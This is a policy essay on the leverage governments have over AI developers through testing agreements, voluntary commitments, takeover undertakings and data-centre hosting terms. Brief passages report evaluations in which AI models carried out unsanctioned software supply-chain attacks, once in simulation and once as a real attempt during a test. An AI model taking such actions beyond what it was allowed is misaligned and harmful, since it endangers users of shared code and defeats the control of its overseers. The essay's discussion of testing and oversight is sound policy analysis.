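Cooperation is also good for a company's reputation. OpenAI lists wider adoption of AI and greater trust among the benefits of its work with the testers. A bank that hesitates to use a chatbot may be reassured to learn that government specialists have tested the chatbot's defenses, even though the institute does not offer its tests as a guarantee.

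A developer could also reasonably expect that working closely with a ministry will help it to sell there. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy. The memorandums formally rule out such a link. Google's participation, for example, "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" it when it bids for government work. Yet DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic presented the project as building on its memorandum. DSIT may have made that choice on merit alone.

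Voluntary testing may also make a law less likely. TechRepublic noted in 2024 that the leading American companies preferred voluntary oversight to legal requirements. It is hard to show that the British agreements prevented any particular law, but a minister who can point to successful tests has less reason to use parliamentary time to make them compulsory.

These motives help explain why Singapore got less than Britain. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in its use of Claude relative to population, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Neither the usage nor the investment secured early access to models. Britain's large testing team, and the intelligence agencies behind it, seem to have mattered more than money or customers. One comparison can't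 settle this, since Singapore may not have pressed for early access and Washington may not have wanted Singapore to have it.

Singapore has also approached a company that sells other firms' models. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports a June 2026 memorandum with Microsoft on testing. Microsoft's cloud service offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft can help Singapore test models already on sale, but it is less likely to be free to share another company's unreleased model.

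### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, protect the weights and publish reports on what the models can do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

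A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would score zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. A company can also earn points with a well-written web page. Anthropic, for example, publishes an account of how it meets its commitments, with details of its rewards for finding flaws and its channels for staff complaints, but an outsider cannot tell from this how well the channels work. Several commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of mid-2023, so some companies could argue that they had little to report.

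At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would identify and handle severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted published policies from twelve companies in December 2025, ten months after the original sixteen's deadline. Those twelve were 60% of the signatories. IBM, Samsung and Mistral were among the signatories that had not published one. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu AI of Beijing had signed in Seoul.

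A count of policies is easy to verify but is weak evidence of how companies behave. A company can publish a policy and fail to follow it, or rewrite it when a new model is about to cross one of its limits. Several companies had already updated their policies by the time of METR's count, which would be the same whether the updates tightened the policies or loosened them.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 but called it experimental, and treated that label as giving it more time to publish a safety report. It published none until mid-April, and critics found that one thin. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had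 examined the model. Its 2023 promise to the White House covered all significant new public releases but did not define "public" or "significant".

For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The index includes Chinese developers and is based on more than paperwork. But the grades reflect the judgement of a small panel, chosen by a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. They also measure good practice in general, so a company could get a D without having broken any promise.

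On this evidence, companies are fairly good at producing documents, and the leading developers keep more of their promises than the rest. The scores do not measure whether a company would keep a promise if that meant losing money or time.

### Checking a promise without power to enforce it

Governments can check some promises without a company's cooperation. Anyone can see whether a company has published its policy. A government can also test a promise about a product, as the British testers did when they attacked OpenAI's safeguards again after each repair. This requires skilled staff and a record of what the product did before the change. Indonesia and Malaysia had only a letter and a meeting as evidence when they let Grok return.

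Promises about a company's internal practices are harder to check, because testing the product does not show whether staff followed their own safety policy or how well they guard the model weights. For that, a government needs documents and conversations with employees. Canada's AI safety institute, for example, obtained OpenAI's protocols.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows how such a check can work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. Interviews let a reviewer compare several people's accounts of the same event, which are harder to stage than a document. Anthropic still decided what to hand over, so METR could confirm the company's claims more easily than it could uncover something the company preferred to hide.

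By late 2026 Anthropic was giving a METR team "employee-like access". A reviewer with such access depends less on what the company chooses to show. After the summer's incidents, METR also proposed questions that outside investigators should answer when an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and the access they would need. A host government could ask for the same access for its own institute or for a reviewer it trusts. The company can end either arrangement at any time.

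A government can make a promise enforceable by putting it in a contract. A health ministry buying AI services could require testing access and prompt incident reports, and stop paying if the company didn't provide them. These terms would bind the company for as long as it wanted the ministry's money. Using a contract this way would also contradict the memorandums' rule that voluntary cooperation and government purchasing stay separate, so the ministry would have to set the same terms for every bidder.

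### When access stops

The British institute faced this problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An evaluator without legal power can still do several things.

A government without an agreement can test a model after release, as an ordinary customer. These tests show how well the safeguards work but reveal less about the abilities behind them, because customers do not get a helpful-only version. They also come too late to change the product before release.

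If downloadable models keep trailing closed ones in hacking ability by only about half a year, a government without access to a new closed model can expect to test a similar one within that time, without any company's permission. Testing that model would not show how the closed one behaves or how good its safeguards are.

An institute that lacks access to a model may have a counterpart abroad that has it. The British institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. But findings about an unreleased model are likely to be confidential, so a partner may be able to share little more than its methods.

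The institute can also publish its findings. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release, and on 28 September the institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Publishing unwelcome results shows that the testers are independent, but it may make a company less willing to invite them again. Withholding such results would preserve the institute's access but give the public less reason to trust the tests.

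Testers also have to show that they can be trusted with a dangerous model. In one of the incidents at the British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real supply-chain attack during a test. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models and later probed its systems. Developers can cite such incidents to refuse access, so an institute that cannot compel them has to address the incidents before it asks for the next model.

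## Do promises made to win approval for an investment last?

The testing agreements in Britain and Australia are not legally binding, but a company that wants to buy a local firm will often make binding promises if pressed, because someone in the host country may be able to delay or refuse the purchase until it goes through. These promises have mostly concerned jobs, headquarters and spending. Companies seem to keep promises that include a specific number and cost little, but the promises rarely last more than about five years.

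### Who sets the conditions and who enforces them

Britain has two separate systems. In one, the Takeover Panel, an independent regulator, applies the Takeover Code to bids for public companies. The same rules apply to foreign and British bidders because, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *Guide to UK Takeovers* explains, only the target's status matters.

Britain's rules on promises made in takeovers date from 2010, when the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury and then closed a British chocolate factory. The business secretary pressed the Takeover Panel to change its Takeover Code (ICAEW, *Stricter M&A takeover rules demand clear post-offer plans* (2025)). In December 2014 the Panel separated statements of intention from post-offer undertakings (Takeover Panel (2014)). A statement of intention has to be honest and reasonable when the company makes it. The company may later change its mind,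 but it must consult the Panel if it does so within twelve months. A post-offer undertaking is voluntary but binding. The Panel can require a company that gives one to submit written reports and appoint an independent supervisor, and it can ask a court to enforce the promise (Conventus Law (2016)).

Ministers can only press a bidder to offer an undertaking, and they don't decide its terms. The Panel enforces those terms without considering whether they serve the country well.

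Under the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can block the purchase or attach conditions, and a buyer that breaks the conditions risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. The conditions must address a risk to national security. An order to protect model weights from theft would easily qualify, and an order to let the AI Security Institute test for dangerous abilities might too. An order meant only to save jobs would be hard to justify.

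Under the Investment Canada Act's broader test, a large foreign takeover must bring a "net benefit" to Canada. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa argues U.S. Steel broke job-protection pledges* lists employment, technology, productivity and competition among the factors. The minister who accepts a buyer's undertakings also enforces them, first with a demand letter and then in court.

### SoftBank and Arm

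In July 2016 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank offered about £24 billion for Arm, the Cambridge company that designs the processors in almost all smartphones. Britain had voted to leave the EU less than a month earlier, and Theresa May, the new prime minister, had promised to look harder at foreign takeovers. SoftBank gave the first post-offer undertakings under the new rules.

Arm (2016) announced that SoftBank would double Arm's British staff within five years and employ more people abroad. City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs* reports that the companies published a starting count of 4,401 employees worldwide as of 5 September 2016. Doubling the British part of that meant employing at least 3,498 people in Britain by autumn 2021, according to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*. SoftBank also had to keep the share of technical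 staff at 76.7%, so it could not meet the target by hiring only non-technical staff, and keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for five years.

The Takeover Panel announced no breach when the deadline passed, which suggests SoftBank met the target. It is harder to say how many of those jobs the undertaking created, because Arm was already hiring before the bid.

In March 2022, six months after the deadline, Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its staff, or about 1,000 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. Nvidia's plan to buy the company had just collapsed. The undertaking required a certain headcount "by, and at the end of" the five years, so SoftBank could cut jobs afterwards. In September 2023 Arm listed its shares on New York's Nasdaq exchange, although British ministers had lobbied for London. The undertakings did not cover stock listings, so they would not have required a London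 listing even if they had still been in force. Arm's headquarters stayed in Cambridge.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017), the law firm that advised the Panel on the Arm case, expected such undertakings to remain rare. A bidder gives up freedom by offering one, and has little reason to do so unless it fears political opposition.

### US Steel and Stelco

US Steel bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007 for about $2 billion. To pass Canada's net-benefit test, it made promises on production, employment, capital spending and research. The production and employment promises ran for three years, to October 2010.

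Then the financial crisis cut demand for steel, and US Steel closed most of its Canadian operations. Tony Clement, the industry minister, sent a demand letter on 5 May 2009 (Government of Canada, 2009). He was not satisfied with the reply, and in July the government took the company to court, the first such case under the Act. US Steel argued that events beyond its control had caused any breach, according to Davies' *Foreign Investors Cannot Use Statutory Privilege to Avoid Disclosure*. Walid Hejazi, a professor at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto, told Canadian HR Reporter that a company that promises a level of employment has to maintain it even if the economy collapses, unless the promise includes an exception for that.

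The court could have fined US Steel up to C$10,000 a day from 1 November 2008 (Parliament raised the maximum to C$25,000 in 2024). By the time the case ended in December 2011, the fine for one breach would have reached a little over C$11 million, roughly 0.6% of the purchase price. Running mills without customers would probably have cost far more. A forced sale was a more serious threat, and Fasken's *Federal Court of Canada Grants Lakeside Steel Intervener Status in US Steel* (2009) reports that the court allowed a rival steelmaker to argue for one.

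No court ruled on whether US Steel had broken its promises. The government dropped the case in return for what the minister, Christian Paradis, called "significant new and enhanced undertakings" (Government of Canada (2011)). According to a statement to Parliament on openparliament.ca, US Steel had to keep operating in both Hamilton and Lake Erie until 2015 and raise its promised capital spending by a quarter, to C$250 million. The original employment promise had expired more than a year before the settlement, and the published terms did not include a new number of jobs.

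US Steel permanently stopped making steel in Hamilton at the end of 2013 but kept some finishing work there, so it still operated in the city. Its Canadian subsidiary sought protection from creditors in 2014. The next year the government refused to release the settlement, saying the law forbade this without the company's consent (Steel Market Update (2015)). The Ontario Court of Appeal later overturned a judge's refusal to give access to the document in the insolvency case, according to Koskie Minsky's *Ontario Court of Appeal Overturns CCAA Judge* (2016). For four years, therefore, employees and pensioners could not check the company's conduct against the full text of its promises.

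The theory of the obsolescing bargain suggests that Canada should have gained bargaining power once US Steel owned mills it could not move. But a company with factories in several countries can leave one idle and keep producing elsewhere. An AI developer could do the same with a research office more easily, because it could offer the staff jobs abroad.

### Joint ventures in China's car industry

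Some governments have used access to their market to get know-how directly. For decades, China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese firms and capped the foreign share at 50%. Its 1994 policy also required research centres and local parts. China lifted the cap in 2022.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, measured what the Chinese partners learned. They used J.D. Power's data on malfunctions and drivers' ratings for nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. The malfunction rate of Chinese cars fell by over 75% in those years, which made it hard to separate the effect of the joint ventures from other causes of improvement.

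Bai and colleagues looked at what each car was especially good at. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with FAW made cars that used little fuel. If the partners were learning from the joint ventures, the cars Brilliance designed on its own should have had relatively good engines, and FAW's should have been relatively economical. The study found this pattern, but it was weak. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some measure of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models. Overall, the ownership link accounted for 8.3% of the partners' improvement in quality. An earlier draft, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2020), estimated a quality gain of 3.8% to 12.7% from 2007 to 2014 and a profit gain of 1.0% to 3.5%.

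The pattern might have had other causes, such as partners choosing each other for their strengths. But it also appeared in ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese firms knew too little about passenger cars to have strengths of their own. Patents did not explain it either. Part of the know-how seems to have moved with workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers. The estimate shows that forcing foreign carmakers to share ownership added only modestly to what the Chinese industry learned from having them in the country. It does not measure that broader learning, which could have been large.

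Local partners would probably gain less in AI. A Chinese partner could watch cars being built, but a local firm that resells access to a hosted model sees only the model's answers. Even a copy of the weights would teach the firm little about how to train the next model, because most of that knowledge is held by staff who have trained one. Three such researchers founded Mistral in 2023 after working at the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta, and France had not needed a joint venture to gain their expertise. Their case suggests that a host government should care less about who owns shares in a local office than about whether the office trains large models and whether its staff may leave to start competitors. A government can limit non-compete clauses through employment law without the developer's agreement.

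China also had more leverage over carmakers than most governments will have over AI developers. Its early tariff on cars was about 250%, so a carmaker that refused a joint venture gave up most of the market. An AI developer, by contrast, can serve customers from abroad over the internet.

### TikTok's American business

The United States has gone further and forced a foreign company to give up control of a business. The Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, a video app that succeeded mainly because of the AI system that chooses which videos each user sees. American politicians feared that China's government could use the app to collect data or influence what Americans watched.

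A law of April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting. The president decides whether a sale is a "qualified divestiture", as the law requires. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) sets out the two conditions. A foreign adversary must no longer control the app, which rules out a stake of 20% or more. The app must also have no operational relationship with its former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement while the two governments negotiated. The deal closed in January 2026.

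The table is based on Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* and, for the algorithm's ownership, the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China’s Digital Platforms* (2026).

| Part of the business | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Shares in the new joint venture | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX of Abu Dhabi, 15% each; ByteDance, 19.9%; other investors, the rest |
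| Board | Seven members, most of them American, including TikTok's global chief executive |
| American users' data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it; the joint venture licenses a copy, which it retrains and tests on American data |
| Rules on content | The joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | American subsidiaries of TikTok's global business |

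ByteDance kept the algorithm largely because of China's export rules. On 28 August 2020, during Trump's first attempt to force a sale, China began requiring permission to export "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" (CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020)), so ByteDance could no longer sell the algorithm without Beijing's agreement. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, a deputy head of China's internet regulator said the two sides had agreed to license the right to use the algorithm. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Politics* (2025) concluded that only a licence approved by China could satisfy both governments' statements, and that Beijing also wanted to show that its new export controls worked.

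A licence is hard to reconcile with a ban on cooperation over the algorithm. In *Letter to TikTok USDS*, Senator Markey (2026) called the licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had tried to prevent, and asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy or would keep supplying updates. He also doubted that the joint venture could check what it had received. The algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had earlier cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. If ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, the venture would have to choose between checking it carefully and installing it quickly.

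ITIF's *Five Takeaways From the TikTok Deal* (2026) argues the opposite, that the app, the data and the algorithm are now beyond the Chinese Communist Party's authority. The Justice Department also accepted that the venture was independent, though it relied largely on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. In August 2026 the government lifted its ban on TikTok on official devices. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) summarises a Politico investigation from October which found that American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's teams abroad, including on moderation, and still used ByteDance's messaging software. The investigation found no evidence that Chinese officials saw American data or controlled what the app recommended.

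The United States had great leverage over TikTok because the app had 82 million daily users there and a US law could shut it down. It won control of daily operations but not ownership of the technology, and nobody outside the venture can yet confirm how independent the algorithm is. A smaller country that ordered an AI developer to sell its local business should expect less. It might get offices, contracts and customer records, but the developer's home government might refuse to let the model weights leave.

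### DeepMind and promises about research

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The British government had almost no formal way to set conditions on the purchase. DeepMind was a private company, so the Takeover Code did not apply, and binding post-offer undertakings did not exist until the following year. Ministers could intervene in a merger only on a few grounds, such as national security, and DeepMind had so little revenue that the purchase probably would not have qualified for review.

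Pfizer's bid for the drug company AstraZeneca a few months later shows what a buyer worried about political opposition might have offered. Fieldfisher's *Market reCap November 2014 edition* (2014) lists Pfizer's five-year promises, which included finishing a research centre in Cambridge, basing key scientific managers in Britain and keeping a minimum share of staff there. Pfizer made them because its bid, which was much larger than the DeepMind deal, had caused a political row, whereas few politicians took an interest in DeepMind. AstraZeneca turned the bid down anyway.

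Similar promises from Google would have changed little. DeepMind stayed in London and grew many times over without them, and a five-year term would have ended in early 2019, before the first widely used chatbots. Promises about control might have mattered more. Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board to oversee how it used their technology, but they had no regulator to enforce the promise, and Google never published the board's membership. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had failed in a long effort to win more independence. Google merged it with its Californian AI team in 2023.

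Under current law, Google would have to notify the government before such a purchase, and ministers could demand security measures or access for testers as a condition of approval. This power helps only when a foreign company buys a British one. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their own London offices, and Google already owns DeepMind, so none of them needs such approval to expand, shrink or move its research.

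The research terms in recent memorandums, such as Britain's with Google DeepMind and Australia's with Anthropic, are as unenforceable as the testing terms, so a developer could close its local laboratory without breaking any binding promise. Skilled people who don't want to leave London probably do more than the memorandum to keep DeepMind there.

If a government does get the chance to set binding terms, it has to choose promises it can check.

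| Promise | How to check it | How a company can meet it without giving what the host wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of technical staff | Payroll on a fixed date | Cut jobs the day after |
| Headquarters | Where senior managers work | Keep the address and make the decisions elsewhere |
| Capital spending | Audited accounts | Count money it would have spent anyway |
| Keep a site open | Inspection | Leave only minor work there |
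| Independent control of an algorithm | Code review, access logs, staff interviews | Rely on the former owner's updates |
| Important research | Expert judgement | Give the local team less important projects |
| Outside testing before release | Whether testers got the model, and when | Hand it over too late, or with safeguards on |

Promises about research are the hardest of these to specify. A headcount doesn't show whether the researchers work on the newest models, and a developer could meet a headcount target by hiring sales engineers. A government could instead ask for a minimum amount of computing power for the local laboratory, or for a certain share of its staff to have access to unreleased models. An auditor could check both from the company's records.

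Testing access is easier to specify than important research because access was either given by a certain date or it was not. The promise could also last as long as the company owns the laboratory, which would avoid the problem that Britain had with Arm. A buyer would want something in return for a promise with no end date, most likely a lower price. The local founders and their investors would then receive less money, so some of them would set up their next company in the United States.

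## What can a country obtain by hosting data centres?

A company that wants to build a large AI data centre needs land, permits and as much electricity as a city uses, so it has to deal with the host government from the start, unlike a developer that only opens an office. In return, the host can ask for a share of the computing power, guaranteed access to models, security standards, audit rights and incident reports. Governments have mostly asked for investment, jobs and computing power. The published terms in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Britain, Brazil and Australia do not require testing of AI models or reports of incidents involving them.

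### What a host can offer

Electricity is now the scarcest resource a host can offer. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) are waiting for a grid connection, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), and a new AI campus can wait years. The UAE can move faster because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 GW around the clock, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres. They will need both because, at full load, the first gigawatt of the AI campus near Abu Dhabi would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use today.

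Norway's attraction is cheap electricity. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them, pays 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour at Narvik, in the Arctic, compared with a European average of 10 cents, according to TIME's figures in Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026). At those prices, a site drawing a constant 1 GW would save about $570 million a year.

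Governments also offer money. Norway's export credit agency, Eksfin, was among the lenders that committed $790 million to the Narvik site in May 2026 (Nscale (2026)). Brazil is suspending federal taxes on data-centre equipment, at an estimated cost of R$5.2 billion in 2026 (Neves (2026)). A government can be a customer too, since its ministries and hospitals may want models that run on computers inside the country.

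### The published terms

OpenAI negotiates with governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, and uses the name Stargate for its data-centre projects. Its first agreement was with the UAE, in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts (MW) to open in 2026, and Emirati investment in OpenAI's American sites. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reports that the UAE would match every dollar it spent at home with one in the United States. OpenAI also said that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not say at what price, with which models or for how long.

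To get American chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. It gave up much of its alternative to working with American partners before construction began, which leaves it less able to resist if those partners later change the terms.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate Norway* a planned 230 MW data centre at Narvik, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, said they would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, but OpenAI made no such promise. In September, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips, so that its models could run on British computers for public services, banks and national security.

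Brazil and Australia have published conditions for all data-centre companies instead of negotiating with one. Under Brazil's Redata law of September 2026, a company that takes the tax relief must direct at least 10% of the capacity to the domestic market, research institutions or the state. It can instead spend an extra 10% of the value of the equipment on research and development, as Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil* explains. Either way, it must also invest 2% of that value in Brazil. On $1 billion of equipment, that means $20 million, or $120 million if the company reserves no capacity.

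The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) asks large providers to offer computing power to start-ups, researchers and non-profits on favourable terms, and to base engineers in the country. The expectations create no new legal duties, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, but the government penalises energy-intensive projects that fall short by giving them no priority in federal assessments.

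| Host | Computing power for local users | Terms on AI safety | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, with OpenAI (May 2025) | No reserved share | No testing, audits or incident reports | First 200 MW close to opening in October 2026 |
| Norway, with OpenAI (July 2025) | "Priority access" promised by Aker and Nscale, with no share or price | None | Building continues, but Microsoft has rented the capacity meant for OpenAI |
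| Britain, with OpenAI (September 2025) | OpenAI's models to run locally for sensitive uses | None | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |
| Brazil, by law (September 2026) | 10%, or extra research spending | None on AI models; conditions on energy, water and investment | Implementing decree still unpublished the day after the president signed the law |
| Australia, by published expectations (March 2026) | "Favourable terms", with no share | None on AI models; operators should limit physical and digital access | Covers new and expanded sites |

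The contracts behind OpenAI's three announcements may contain more safety terms than the announcements do, especially in the UAE, where the US government attached its own security conditions to the chips. A practical reason for the lack of safety terms is that the company asking for the permit and the power is often a builder such as Nscale, which has no right to let anyone test OpenAI's models. A government could get around this by allowing the builder to rent only to developers that report incidents to the national AI safety institute.

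Brazil's 10% is the firmest promise of local capacity, but a company can meet it by selling to Brazilian banks at full price, which it might have done anyway. A cheaper rate for universities would cost the company more and help researchers more. Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026) mentions sanctions for noncompliance, though Agência Brasil's *Sancionado regime especial para incentivar instalação de datacenters* (2026) notes that companies cannot fully use the benefits until the government issues further regulations. Neves reports that a dispute inside the government over natural gas delayed the decree. The delay matters because the largest tax suspensions expire at the end of 2026.

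### What the companies have built

A company can use a data centre it has not yet built as leverage over the host. OpenAI has scaled back two of its three projects, including Stargate UK, which it paused on 9 April 2026. It told Quartz (2026) that it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" were in place. Computer Weekly adds that its regulatory concerns were mainly about copyright, which in Britain limits how developers may train on other people's work. OpenAI had made no commitments, so it lost little by pausing, while the government, which had promoted the project, now had a reason to give OpenAI the copyright rules it wanted.

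A week later Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at Narvik from 2027. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been in talks about the site but never reached an agreement. OpenAI told ITPro that it would still get computing power in Norway through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). Construction is continuing, and Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) reports that the contractor now has orders for three buildings totalling 100 MW, due for completion in 2027. It is unclear whether the promise of priority access for Norwegians covers the capacity that Microsoft rents.

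War has complicated Abu Dhabi's plans to host data centres. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say the authorities will probably split the rest of the planned 5 GW campus among several sites, some of them underground, with air defences. Work on the first phase is continuing. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described its first 200 MW as almost finished in October, though The National wrote later that month that the extent of progress was unclear.

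### When the host's position is strongest

Whether a host gains bargaining power as a project advances depends on how much of the money goes into assets that cannot be moved. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that a 1 GW AI data centre costs about $35 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein counts $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure for each rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Across the whole site, that is about $20 billion for hardware and $15 billion for infrastructure such as buildings, electrical equipment and cooling.

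Other estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in running costs, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Nvidia's estimate is $50 to 60 billion, which Bernstein thinks is based on later, more expensive chips.

Suppose the hardware loses 30% of its value each year and the infrastructure, including the grid connection, loses 4%. Any realistic rates would show the same pattern.

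| Stage of a 1 GW project | Value of hardware, which can move | Value of infrastructure, which stays |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 0 | 0 |
| Buildings finished, no chips yet | 0 | $15 billion |
| Chips installed | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Two years later | $9.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Five years later | $3.4 billion | $12.2 billion |

Before construction, the company can walk away at almost no cost, so the host can't ask for more than its site's advantage over the next best one is worth. That advantage may still be large. At these rates, new chips waiting for electricity lose about $500 million in value a month. A country that can connect a site six months sooner than its rivals saves the company about $3 billion, which is worth more than five years of Norway's cheap electricity. An obligation to report incidents would cost the company very little by comparison, so a host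 with power to spare could probably get one if it asked.

Once the buildings are up, the host gains bargaining power over the owner, a shift known as the obsolescing bargain. This power is probably greatest in the months before the site gets electricity, when the owner has spent $15 billion and earned nothing. It weakens once the site is running, because local customers then rely on the service and the host may have built power stations for the site that nobody else needs. After about five years, the owner must decide whether to spend another $20 billion on new chips. The host can then ask for new terms, but the owner can put the new chips in another country.

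A government that made surprise demands in the months before a data centre was switched on would deter other investors, so it does better to agree its terms early and grant what the company wants in stages. A 1 GW site built in five phases costs about $7 billion per phase, and the government can wait to connect each phase until the company has met its obligations for the previous one. Brazil's tax relief similarly suspends the taxes at first and cancels them permanently only when the company has met the conditions. A company that falls short would presumably have to pay them.

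All this pressure falls on the site's owner. At Narvik, the owner is now Nscale, whose largest shareholder is the Norwegian company Aker. OpenAI was only a prospective tenant and did not lose a building when it left. A host that wants leverage over a developer needs the developer to invest its own money in the site, or at least to sign a long lease that is expensive to break.

### What control of a building does not give

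Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project* reports that G42, the Emirati AI company, builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle run it. The UAE can inspect such a building, cut its power or send in the police to seize the servers, but it would still not have a working model. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and hold the keys abroad, so that the servers can read the weights only while the developer allows it.

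Hosting a data centre also does not guarantee that a country will keep its access to the developer's service. The developer can close accounts remotely, and the American order of June 2026 showed how suddenly a government can make it do so. Export licences may also restrict who can use the chips and for what. A host that seized the chips could run a downloadable model on them for a while, but would struggle to get repairs or replacements. It would gain more from a contract that let it rent a fixed share of the chips in an emergency. On Bernstein's figures, a 1 GW site holds about 427,000 chips, so 1% would be about 4,300, or roughly half the number that OpenAI talked about renting in Britain.

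Inspectors at a data centre can count racks, measure electricity use and check who comes in, but they cannot tell what a model is able to do. The host country has more authority over physical security than over any other safety practice, because its own police and armed forces have to protect the site. It can reasonably demand an audit of the locks, staff checks and entry records, and a prompt report of every break-in. The developer also wants to protect its model weights from theft, so it has little reason to refuse.

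### Trading sites for guaranteed access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has proposed an arrangement for middle powers that goes further than any existing agreement. A middle power would work with frontier companies to build secure data centres on its territory, and the companies would guarantee it access to their best models. Its businesses would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and its armed forces would get access comparable to that of American forces.

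The author argues that companies would also gain, because sites abroad would strengthen their position against their own government, which had threatened Anthropic over its limits on the use of its models. With wide use of AI in the host country and large investments in the companies, they would lose more by cutting the country off. The author adds that middle powers should be ready to turn to China if the United States still refused access, but admits that parts of this plan are far outside what politicians would now consider.

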